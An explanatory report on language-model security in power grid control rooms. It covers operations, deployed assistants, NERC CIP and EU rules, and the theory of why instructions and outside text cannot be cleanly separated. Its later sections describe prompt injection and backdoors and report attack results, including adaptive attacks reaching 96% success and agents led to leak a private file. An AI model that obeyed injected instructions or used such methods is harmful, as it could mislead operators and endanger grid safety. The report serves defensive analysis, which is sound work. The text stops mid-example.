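# Security risks of open-weight and closed language models in power grid control

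## How a grid is controlled and where language models enter

Power grid control means keeping an electricity network supplied and its equipment within safe limits from moment to moment. Operators do this from control rooms with specialised software, and some have begun to add language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Utilities seldom train these models themselves. They either download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned parameters, or send text to a company that runs a closed model and keeps its parameters private. An outsider may be able to make either kind misbehave, but the outsider's opportunities and the checks a utility can do for itself differ between the two.

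### What a control room does

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US federal energy regulator, gives two physical reasons why a grid is hard to control. Storing electricity in bulk is still difficult and expensive, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it. Power also spreads over every available path from generators to customers, so nobody can simply direct it along a chosen one.

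On the American grid the current alternates 60 times a second. This frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. The sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky can cause a dip from Miami to Toronto. Governors, the automatic speed controls on turbines, respond in a fraction of a second. If the frequency still drops very low, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to prevent a wider blackout. When a power line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If that overloads them, protective relays (devices that sense faults and open circuit breakers) may disconnect them too, and the failure spreads. The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England.

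Control-room staff therefore have to monitor the state of the grid continuously. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers measurements from the field and sends commands to remote equipment. Even a small or mid-sized operator receives thousands of measurements every few seconds, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review of control-room practice from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The energy management system (EMS) adds analytical software. Its state estimator combines the measurements, some of which are missing or wrong, with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the voltages and power flows that best fit the data. The transmission industry body NATF describes the EMS as the operator's primary tool and lists controlling generators and managing reserve generation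 among its functions.

SCADA and EMS belong to operational technology (OT), which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An error in OT can therefore move a switch, whereas an error in an office system spoils a document or a bill.

After estimating the grid's current state, the software tests how the grid would respond to equipment failures. Operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the unexpected loss of any single important generator or line. Contingency analysis checks this by removing one element at a time from the network model and recalculating the flows. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic training grid in which one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two each run at about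 70% of their thermal limit. If one of them fails, a quick mental estimate puts the last line at 140% of its limit, a 40% overload that would trip it and might start a cascade. The full calculation gives an overload of 34.8%. For a territory as large as the Western Interconnection, the software may work through more than 9,000 such cases in each run. Reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most utilities make one every five.

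When the analysis predicts a violation, operators start with steps that cost nothing, such as switching a line or a capacitor (a device that raises local voltage). Next they redispatch, which means ordering some generators to produce more and others less. As a last resort, they shed load, which means cutting off customers on purpose. For some violations, they have only 15 minutes to act. A little of this work is automatic, but people take most control actions by talking with field crews and other control centres. Before acting on a predicted violation, a transmission operator generally submits its plan to a reliability coordinator, the body with the widest view and the highest authority.

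Anderson and colleagues stress that contingency analysis gives correct results only if it uses the correct switch positions and generator outputs. A false entry can make a dangerous grid look safe even if the calculations contain no errors.

### What a language model adds

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which calculates an output from its inputs and a set of learned numbers called weights (or parameters). Training adjusts the weights. For a language model, the first and by far the largest round of training is pre-training, in which a developer trains the network on a very large body of general text. A utility can then train the model a little further on its own material. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes this as a way to save data, time and computing power.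 Often a utility skips this further training and only writes a prompt.

A prompt is text that sets out the task and whatever background the task needs. Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, write the relation as

Output = LLM(Input | Prompt)

where LLM stands for the large language model. The prompt might define the job of sorting messages about equipment failures, and the input would be one message. Since a prompt can also hold grid data or internal procedures, it may be sensitive in its own right. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run software or propose actions.

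Language models appeal to grid operators because so much of their work involves text. When *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed an assistant for control rooms, the North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, and operators also have regional rules and local procedures. So far, though, language models have mostly been adopted for office work. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other security agencies, describes them as typically running in business networks, where they may work on data exported from operational technology (OT). Closer to the equipment, the usual tools are smaller predictive models that flag anomalies or forecast wear.

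### Four levels of authority

The harm a wrong output can do depends mostly on what happens to it next. A model may read public or office text, advise an operator, propose a structured action, or execute one.

At the reading level, the model sorts customers' outage reports, summarises maintenance notes or searches procedures, and its output is a label or a paragraph. If it files a report of a fallen line under billing complaints, a crew sets out late. If it misquotes a procedure, someone may follow the incorrect version. It can also disclose material from its prompt to someone unauthorised to see it. These failures can do harm, but the grid itself keeps running as before. Stewart and colleagues would accept full automation of writing outage texts to customers.

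Using a language model to advise operators brings it closer to the physical system. Choi and colleagues designed eGridGPT to analyse procedures, suggest actions, test them in a simulated copy of the grid and recommend one, with a human operator making the final decision. NIST lists inaccurate information that leads operators to act inappropriately among the incidents an OT system may face, with or without AI. A model could cause such an incident by advising that a grid is secure when one more failure would load a line to 135% of its rating. A good operator will often catch the error, but CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need. The operator's check is also weakest when there are only 15 minutes to decide.

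A structured action is a command in a format that other software can accept, such as opening a particular breaker or setting a generator's output in megawatts. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025), a review of possible uses, describes a model that turns an operator's sentence about favouring a hospital district in a storm into precise control commands. These uses are proposals, and the review calls for rigorous testing before any live use. The fixed format has an advantage over prose because a program can test the command against the network model before anyone approves it. It also makes approval quick, perhaps too quick, because a busy operator may not notice that one wrong identifier has sent a sound command to the wrong substation.

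When the model executes commands itself, no person reviews its output before it reaches the equipment. A wrong command can disconnect customers, or overload a line and trigger the relays. CISA advises caution with active AI systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Stewart and colleagues reach a similar ordering by rating the possible consequences of an attacker manipulating the AI in various grid applications. They rate predictive maintenance lowest and autonomous grid control highest. Their ratings cover AI in general and are based on expert judgement rather than incident counts, and they note that the severity of a given use will vary with how a utility integrates it.

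They rate software that locates faults as moderate to high consequence, even though it switches nothing, because it is a precursor to grid control. The same reasoning applies to a language model that only labels messages. If a second program dispatches crews or changes settings based on the label without human review, the model has more authority than its labeling task suggests.

### Open weights, closed weights and where the model runs

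An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Many writers, including Li and colleagues, call these models open-source, even though the developer may not have published the training data or code. The provider of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights and gives users access through a hosted service.

Whether a model's weights are public and where the model runs are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The confusion is understandable, because a utility that wants everything on its own premises will usually need weights it can download, and Stewart and colleagues describe fully on-premises deployment in terms of open-source and locally adapted models. But an open-weight model can also run on someone else's machines. Li and colleagues tested two this way, running a small Llama model from Meta on rented Amazon servers and using DeepSeek-V3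 through its developer's online service, just as they used the closed models from OpenAI and Google. A closed model can also run in a dedicated cloud environment, apart from the provider's other customers. This is similar to Stewart and colleagues' private-cloud category, which a vendor may manage.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Where the utility's text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, on the utility's servers | Anyone | Nowhere outside the utility |
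| Open-weight, through a hosted service | Anyone | To the host |
| Closed, in a dedicated cloud | The provider | To an environment reserved for the utility |
| Closed, through a shared service | The provider | To the provider |

The middle column is relevant to how an attacker can prepare. White-box access means being able to read a model's weights and internal computations, while black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Everyone, including attackers, has white-box access to an open-weight model, whereas a customer of a closed model has black-box access. Some attackers have even less access. In one case that Li and colleagues consider, the attacker can alter a message on its way to a utility's model but never sees the model's output.

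Moving a model changes who can reach the utility's copy and who handles its data, but not who can study the model. A firewall around an open-weight model keeps outsiders away from that copy, but they can still examine an identical one on their own computers.

### The lost assumption of trusted training

Machine learning for grids is older than language models. Researchers have applied it to forecasting demand, detecting faults and catching electricity theft. Li and colleagues point out that most of this work implicitly assumes that trusted people, such as the utility's own engineers, train the model on data from reliable sources such as smart meters. Under that assumption, a utility knows, at least in principle, what went into its model.

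Training a language model takes more data and money than a utility has, so utilities rely on models pre-trained by others and know little about the text used to train them. Li and colleagues conclude that well-crafted inputs may cause both open and proprietary models to behave unexpectedly.

Utilities could trust how their earlier models were trained, but not the data those models would receive afterwards. Research from 2018 onwards showed that attackers could fool power-system models with altered inputs, and customers who steal electricity have an incentive to falsify meter readings. Some earlier systems also used data from outside the utility; Li and colleagues cite a 2016 project that searched Twitter messages for signs of outages. Language models introduce a new combination, in which the utility no longer knows how its model was made and also feeds it ordinary language, which anyone can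 write.

Two kinds of attack exploit this. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an outsider's instruction instead of its assigned task. The attacker needs no access to the weights, because a customer's message or a document in a search index can carry the text, and the model receives both its task and its material as words. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker must influence the training or alter the weights before they reach the utility, and ordinary tests will miss the fault unless they happen to contain the trigger. Attackers can also use AI to break into utilities, and CISA expects more of them to do so, but that is a separate subject because the model is then the attacker's tool rather than the target.

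Security specialists classify the damage from such attacks by whether it affects integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that information and commands are correct and that nobody has altered them without authority. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read them, and availability means that operators can get them when needed. An injected instruction that turns a blackout report into a routine note violates integrity, a prompt that leaks network data violates confidentiality, and a hosted model that goes offline in a storm is a loss of availability. According to NIST, integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality in OT, with physical safety above all three. For a language model in the office, however, confidentiality can matter more than availability. If the model only searches procedures, operators can manage without it for an afternoon,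 but its files hold network diagrams and asset lists, and CISA notes that such engineering data stays valuable to an adversary for years.

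## Field reports and rules: which models operators run, and where

The most detailed account of a language model used in grid operations comes from California, where the model helps staff review requests to take equipment out of service. Other American reports describe alarm tools, analysis assistants and search tools, many of them prototypes. Most of these accounts identify where the model runs but not which model it is. The location matters because North American reliability standards make it hard for a large operator to run important control systems on a cloud provider's machines.

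### Outage review in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. When a company wants to take a line or a power plant out of service, it files a request, and CAISO staff check whether the grid can operate without the equipment. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (2025) that staff have to verify every entry and that a single error can have serious consequences. The AI tool was still a pilot when they wrote.

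The tool, Genie, comes from OATI, whose other software CAISO already used. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, which relies mostly on an OATI executive, describes agents with separate jobs. One reads the requests and their free-text notes, interprets them using CAISO's dictionary of operational terms, and flags possible discrepancies. Another looks for past outages with similar equipment, locations and procedures. A third compiles a nightly summary for the transmission, generation and reliability departments.

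Staff can also ask Genie questions in a chat window. An engineer might ask which maintenance requests could limit Path 66, the main transmission route between California and Oregon. Genie answers using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt so the model can use and cite them.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Genie was in production by 2026. The article, by Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, covers a conference panel that OATI convened with CAISO and two research organisations. Every day CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night Genie analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. It checks the modelling and the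 market impact, compares each request with past ones and searches for keywords. Genie only makes recommendations. Reviewers see the evidence behind each one and keep the final authority.

Khuhro's eight-minute figure measures speed, and Khuhro gives no figure for accuracy. The article has no count of dangerous requests that Genie failed to flag, or of recommendations that reviewers overruled. When asked how to test for missed events, the panellists recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. That defence depends on reviewers still reading the requests Genie did not flag, which is the work the tool is meant to shorten.

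The free-text notes also matter for security because they come from the many companies that own lines and plants, so text from outside CAISO reaches the model every day. An attacker would need an account at one of those companies, or control of someone else's, which is harder to get than access to a public website but not very hard.

Neither CAISO nor OATI has named the model. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan mention large language models "such as the one powering ChatGPT", but they seem to mean the technology rather than the supplier. Latitude Media reports that Genie's models run entirely in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's data, and that OATI trained them on CAISO's past outages, dictionaries and procedures. Because OATI trained and hosts the models itself, it probably started from an open-weight one, though this is an inference.

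### Alarm tools and analysis assistants

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is still working on eGridGPT, the control-room assistant that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its newer part is an alarm tool called SEA-IT. Kroposki (2025) justifies the tool in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* on the grounds that a control room may receive 1,000 alarms an hour during a disturbance.

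Kroposki's slides include an example in which an operator tells the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports three problems in turn, each with a yes-or-no prompt for the operator. When lines at many substations are down and no measurements are coming in, the prompt is whether to restart the data link. When lines are overloaded, it is whether to run the power-flow calculation again. When frequency is falling, it is whether to redispatch through automatic generation control, the system that sends generators new output targets. Finally, the tool warns that an energy emergency is possible and displays the relevant NERC procedure.

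Two of these three proposals, restarting a link and repeating a calculation, are fairly harmless, but the third would adjust generators. All three reach the operator in the same format, and someone who has just typed yes twice may not think carefully enough about the third. Kroposki also lists full automation of the assistant and its simulations as a next step, and automation "especially in emergency condition" as a function of future control rooms. Such automation is close to the active control that CISA and its partner agencies warn about.

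The laboratory intends the model for local use, and Kroposki wants it to run on a utility's premises and be small enough for a laptop. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, shows SEA-IT running on an on-premises model with funding from the US Department of Energy. NLR's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* describes the assistant as a fine-tuned model, one its developers trained further for the task. None of the three sources names the original model or a utility that uses the tool in live operation.

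EPRI, the research institute of the American power industry, comes closest to stating a preference for open weights. Khuhro reports that EPRI is developing applications that keep operational data separate from the model, and that a utility that cannot accept any outside connection can install them on its own premises with an open-weight model. Khuhro does not say that any utility has done so.

Closed models appear in research that needs no confidential data. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) describes a system built at Argonne National Laboratory in which agents pass plain-language questions to conventional engineering software. One agent handles optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. Another runs the N-1 contingency analysis. The language model chooses the calculation and explains the answer, but the solver computes the numbers.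 The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both closed models that have since been overtaken.

Jin and Kim tested GridMind on standard published test grids, so no utility's network data had to leave its premises. GridMind gave correct solutions with every model they tried, and the smaller models were faster and about as accurate as the larger ones. This is encouraging for a utility that can only run a small model locally, because the language model may not need to be the best available if a solver does the arithmetic. But the tests used ordinary requests, and a model that is accurate on those may still follow an instruction hidden in a document.

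Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a simpler tool, ChatGrid, which answers operators' questions about which plants are generating and where the power is flowing. The American Public Power Association says it runs on "a publicly available large language model". The phrase could mean either a model anyone can download or a service anyone can use, and the difference matters a lot for security.

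### Utilities' own assistants

Stewart and colleagues describe two assistants that utilities run privately. Southern California Edison's Orca helps engineers maintain the company's telecommunications network. It uses RAG to search manuals and network data, and answers questions about devices and fault tickets. Orca works at the reading and advising levels. It supports the communications network rather than the grid itself, but a utility that loses its communications may also be unable to monitor its substations.

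Dairyland Power Cooperative built VoltWrite for itself and now sells it as a service to other rural cooperatives. One use is to support field inspectors who wear augmented-reality glasses. Dairyland promotes VoltWrite as an in-house model that avoids the risks of "open public models", by which it probably means public chat services, not open-weight models. Dairyland does not say in its description whether the base model is open-weight, but it may well be.

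Utilities use closed models more freely in customer service, which is further from the grid. The British supplier Octopus Energy uses a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT to handle 44% of customer inquiries. Stewart and colleagues worry about customers' personal data going to an outside model in such uses.

| System | Task | Authority | Model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (CAISO) | Reviewing outage requests | Advises | Not named, trained on CAISO data | OATI's data centres |
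| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Sorting alarms, proposing responses | Proposes actions for yes-or-no approval | Not named, fine-tuned | On premises |
| EPRI's applications | Working with operational data and alarms | Supports decisions | Open-weight, as an option | On premises, as an option |
| GridMind (Argonne) | Running studies on test grids | Advises, in research | Closed models, including GPT-5 | Not stated |
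| Orca (Southern California Edison) | Answering telecom engineers | Reads and advises | Not named | Private network |
| VoltWrite (Dairyland) | Supporting cooperatives' staff | Reads and advises | Not named | In-house |
| Octopus Energy's chatbot | Answering customers | Reads and replies | Closed (GPT) | Not stated |

### How far to trust these reports

Most of these accounts come from the companies and laboratories that built the systems. OATI sells Genie, and Khuhro's article ends by recommending it. Such accounts are good evidence that a tool exists and of what its makers intend, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. CAISO's own published description supports Khuhro's account of the design and of the operators' final authority, but it predates the production figures. Khuhro credits those figures, including the eight minutes a night, to CAISO's presentation on the panel, so they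 are the operator's numbers as reported by its vendor.

In October 2026, FERC's staff reported on their audits of several utilities' compliance with cybersecurity rules over the previous year. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary, says that auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to those rules. Utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to protected systems and information. The audits are not public, and the summary does not specify which tools were language models. Still, auditors have no product to sell, and their finding suggests that utilities use AI beyond the deployments named in published accounts.

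None of the accounts of these deployments describes a successful attack on the model, but this is weak evidence of safety. If an injected instruction made the model treat an urgent notice as routine, the mistake would look like an ordinary model error, and the utility might correct it without investigating the cause. A utility that did recognise an attack would have reasons not to disclose it.

There has also been little time for attacks to occur. Suppose ten systems ran for a year and complete records showed no successful attacks. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3 successful attacks per system per year, because at that rate ten system-years without one would happen about 5% of the time. This calculation also assumes that attackers' interest stays constant, but it will probably grow as operators give models more authority.

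### Why American control rooms avoid the cloud

NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, writes mandatory standards that FERC approves for the United States. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity, classify the computer systems used to run the high-voltage grid and its larger generators as high, medium or low impact. Most of the requirements apply to the high- and medium-impact systems.

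The standards do not ban cloud services, but utilities lack a way to prove that their use of them complies. Kroposki's slides summarize the effect on language models as "Currently, no cloud service allowed", which is about right as a description of practice in large control rooms. Folkerth, a member of the team drafting new cloud rules, explains the difficulty of proving compliance in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (2026). The existing standards protect identifiable devices and rely heavily on a guarded network perimeter, but a cloud customer buys a service and may have no particular device to identify. FERC likewise says that the standards assumed hardware and software installed and protected on-site.

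More than 100 requirements and parts of requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems. *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, a practitioner's post on Energy Central, says that a cloud provider cannot supply the evidence an auditor would want for these requirements, and that this rules out most cloud use. Alrich says slightly more cautiously in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*, a January 2026 commentary, that larger companies risk a finding of non-compliance if they monitor and operate the grid from the cloud.

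Smaller operators have more freedom because a low-impact control centre can use the cloud. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies already run power plants this way. Some are now growing past 1,500 megawatts, the threshold for medium impact, so their cloud arrangements may stop complying. Stewart and colleagues add that small utilities often buy services from outside and lack the bargaining power to get them changed. These utilities may therefore be the least able to negotiate the terms of a hosted model, even though they can use one most easily.

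NERC's definitions single out equipment whose loss or misuse could harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. An alarm assistant that proposes redispatch during a disturbance could plausibly meet that test. It is easier to argue that a tool that reviews the next day's outages overnight does not, but the operator would have to justify that classification to an auditor.

Even outside the test, a utility cannot send just anything to a hosted model, because the standards also protect information that could help someone attack an important system. The post on Energy Central says storing such information in online software is possible today but rare. *Grid Transformation*, from Texas RE, which enforces the standards in most of Texas, names two standards that apply when this information is in the cloud, one on protecting it and one on controlling who can see it. If an engineer pastes a protected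 network diagram into a prompt, the diagram needs those protections wherever the prompt goes.

Not everyone agrees that real-time work has to stay local. On the panel that Khuhro describes, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant control-room applications in the cloud. This suggests that the obstacle to cloud use is not permanent, although a demonstrated application has not necessarily passed an audit.

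For now, the standards favour local models for real-time uses at large operators. They contain no rule about whether a model's weights are public, and favour open-weight models only because those are easier to install locally. A vendor could also install a closed model inside the utility's perimeter, or run one in a data centre built to meet the standards, as OATI says its data centres are. The operator would then satisfy the preference for controlled hosting without being able to examine the model.

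### Changes, suppliers and the next set of standards

Two other CIP standards affect the choice of model. CIP-010 governs changes to a system's configuration. A utility records a baseline, which includes the operating system, installed software and security patches, and must authorise and document departures from it. This suits ordinary software, but Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's update to its model can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in the baseline. If the utility runs an open-weight model on its own server, it decides when to replace the model file and can put that decision through its change process, even if the baseline has no entry for weights.

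CIP-013, the supply chain standard, requires a plan for managing the risks of buying high- and medium-impact systems, including how vendors disclose vulnerabilities and how the utility verifies that software is genuine. These requirements suit purchases from a vendor under contract, but they are awkward to apply to an open-weight model, which a utility may download for free from a developer that has made it no commitments. The utility can check that its file matches the one the developer published, but it can't tell from this whether the developer trained the model soundly. With a closed model, the utility has a contract and a vendor it can question, but it can examine much less of the model itself.

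FERC considers the supply-chain standards incomplete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025) reports that Order No. 912, in effect since November 2025, directs NERC to identify gaps in the standards, partly because FERC is concerned about counterfeit code and malicious software. Cloud services may also widen a utility's supply-chain duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026).

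Both standards are about to change. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), also called Order No. 919, approved 11 revised CIP standards in March 2026, including new versions of CIP-010 and CIP-013. The revisions accommodate virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several simulated computers. The new CIP-010 also lets operators manage changes by methods other than a fixed baseline. This could suit models, whose behaviour depends on more than a list of installed programs, but the order was written for virtual machines and sets no test for AI.

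The revised standards become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect. The order took effect on May 26, 2026, so that day appears to be July 1, 2028, although Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1, 2028. Utilities may adopt the standards early, and the first date for doing so was in late November 2026.

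Order No. 919 makes shared hardware easier to use but does not settle the question of outside cloud services. NERC has a separate project for that, whose aims include "the adoption and auditability of cloud services". According to Folkerth, the drafting team spent much of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards but gave up because too many would have needed changing. The team now proposes a parallel "100-series" of standards. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls the series more flexible and better suited to systems run by third parties.

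Under the proposal, a utility could keep the old standards for systems with no cloud component, but any system with one would come under the new series. The new requirements would set objectives, and the utility would explain in a security plan how it meets them. HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026) adds that the plan would record how the utility and the cloud provider divide responsibilities. For a hosted language model, that division would have to cover who tests a new version and who investigates a suspicious answer.

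As of August, the proposed 100-series standards placed no obligations on utilities. Folkerth's timetable aimed for a first formal ballot in September 2026, but HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that NERC was still collecting informal comments on four draft standards until August 21, with a ballot expected later in the year. On December 1 the US Department of Energy published guidance on cloud security for the energy sector, but Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* notes that the guidance is voluntary and mentions the CIP standards only once. If NERC and FERC adopt the 100-series, the main regulatory reason for preferring local models will weaken, and utilities will have to compare the two kinds of model more directly on security.

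### International guidance and European law

The guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven partners issued in December 2025 is also voluntary. The agencies ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, use it in operational technology only where there is a good case for it, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge, with safe fallbacks if the AI fails. They do not rank open-weight models above closed ones, but some of their advice affects the choice. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a standing connection back in. A hosted model could work under such a design if it only gave advice, since a person would have to carry any recommendation back to the controls. This limits the damage from a bad answer, but an operator could still believe it.

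The agencies also want operators to ask vendors where a product contains AI and how the vendor uses operators' data. This matters more for tools a utility buys than for those it builds, because a vendor may add a language model to software the utility already uses through a routine update.

The European Union has gone further and made some duties binding. Its AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's explanatory text describes these components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A model that decided when to disconnect customers to protect the grid could qualify, but an assistant that searches procedures or reviews outage requests probably would not, at least while a person checks its work.

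The Act requires accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause errors. The version adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

A utility that chooses an open-weight model still has these duties, because the Act's exemption for some free and open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems. If a utility downloads a general model and turns it into a safety component for its own grid, it legally becomes the system's provider and has to document and test the system, even though someone else trained the model.

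## Theory: why crafted inputs change a model's output, and what access to the weights adds

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist inputs crafted to cause errors, but no current training method can guarantee that a language model, open-weight or closed, will always do so. The two kinds of model differ in how hard it is for an attacker to find an input that works, and in who might notice the search.

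### One channel for instructions and outside text

Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function. In symbols it is f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights and x for the input sequence, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the input into two parts:

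x = s ‖ u

Here s is the operator's trusted instructions, u is text from outside, and the bars mean the software joins them end to end. In an outage-review tool, s might tell the model to flag requests that need an engineer's attention, and u would include the note a line's owner typed into a request. The model should take instructions only from s and use u only for facts, but nothing in the joined sequence enforces this.

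The model first uses one table to turn every token in the sequence into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the word "urgent" gets the same numbers in the operator's instructions as in the owner's note. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with ordinary users' messages and found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the model family. An outsider can therefore use most of the operator's vocabulary.

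The model also receives each token's position, which is a useful hint because the operator's instructions usually come first, but position doesn't identify who wrote the token. Developers also add role markers, which label text as system instructions, a user's message or a tool's output. Pant and colleagues object that the markers are themselves tokens, so an outsider can copy them. Well-designed software can prevent that by reserving the real markers for its own use. Even then, the later layers combine the marker with other clues, and nothing guarantees that they will give it priority.

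The combining happens through attention, in which each layer updates the numbers at one position using a weighted sum over the positions before it. At the position where the model is about to produce output, the sum has two parts:

new value = Σ (over s) α·v + Σ (over u) α·v

Each v is a list of numbers calculated from one token, and each α is the weight that token receives. The second sum is the outsider's contribution. Setting every α in it to zero would prevent the note from misleading the model, but would also prevent the model from reviewing it. The next calculation at that position uses only the total, which does not show who contributed which part.

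Engineers solved similar problems in older technologies by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this ended when a new signalling system gave the commands their own channel. Similarly, a program can send a database the query and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) argues that language models may never get such a fix because they only predict the next token, and so make no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

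Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a theorem. Suppose a test has to decide, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text was trusted or untrusted, and each is equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups of numbers have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible test is wrong 5% of the time. For the embeddings some overlap is certain, since both sides use the same words. For the deeper layers, where the model's decisions form, the theorem assumes it.

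The evidence for that assumption is thin. In a small Llama model, the internal representations of instructions and user text moved apart in the early-middle layers and partly came back together towards the output. But the statistic used measures how far apart the two groups are, so it cannot show that they overlap. The theorem also doesn't apply to some designs, including those that give instructions and data permanently different embeddings and those in which a separate program decides what the model may do. A utility can add such a program to any model, open-weight or closed.

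### Why training lowers the risk without removing it

Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document. This works well against attacks that resemble the training examples. But the same request can be reworded, translated or padded with irrelevant text in endless ways, and training can cover only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those examples doesn't determine what the model will do with the rest.

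Pant and colleagues conclude from their proof that the model must fail on some untested wording. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can lack a guarantee against failure and still never fail. When they tried five familiar kinds of injection on two small open-weight models, both models refused every time, although the wording of their answers changed. The theory explains why nobody can certify a model as immune, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

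In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied what models learn about roles. They placed the same web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal numbers. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then took real conversations, put a user's words inside the markers for tool output, and applied the classifier. In four open-weight models, it gave those words a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's, which showed that the style of the text outweighed its marker.

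How closely an injected command resembled a user's words also predicted whether the attack would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider. The commands that the classifier scored as least like a user's words succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% for those it scored as most like them. They conclude that today's defences mainly recognise familiar attacks. This resemblance is a problem for a utility because a note from a line's owner and an instruction from a shift engineer may use much the same style and vocabulary.

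A model that resists familiar attacks can still be very vulnerable to new ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of test attacks. The rate was 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which used a method that adjusted each attempt to the results of the last.

Even a real 2% would not be safe against a persistent attacker. If attempts succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

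1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for p = 0.02 and n = 100 is about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because a hundred copies of one failed note will probably all fail. But an attacker who varies the attempts and learns from the failures may do better than the formula suggests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits on its actions from outside. The conjecture is unproven, but a utility loses little by following the recommendation even if the conjecture is false. David C similarly advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and considering not using a language model in a system that can't tolerate the remaining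 risk.

### How small changes add up

Crafted inputs are also a problem for much simpler programs. Suppose a program multiplies each of 1,000 grid measurements by a weight, adds the results, and reports a fault when the total is below zero. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01. One set of readings totals −0.5, so the program reports a fault.

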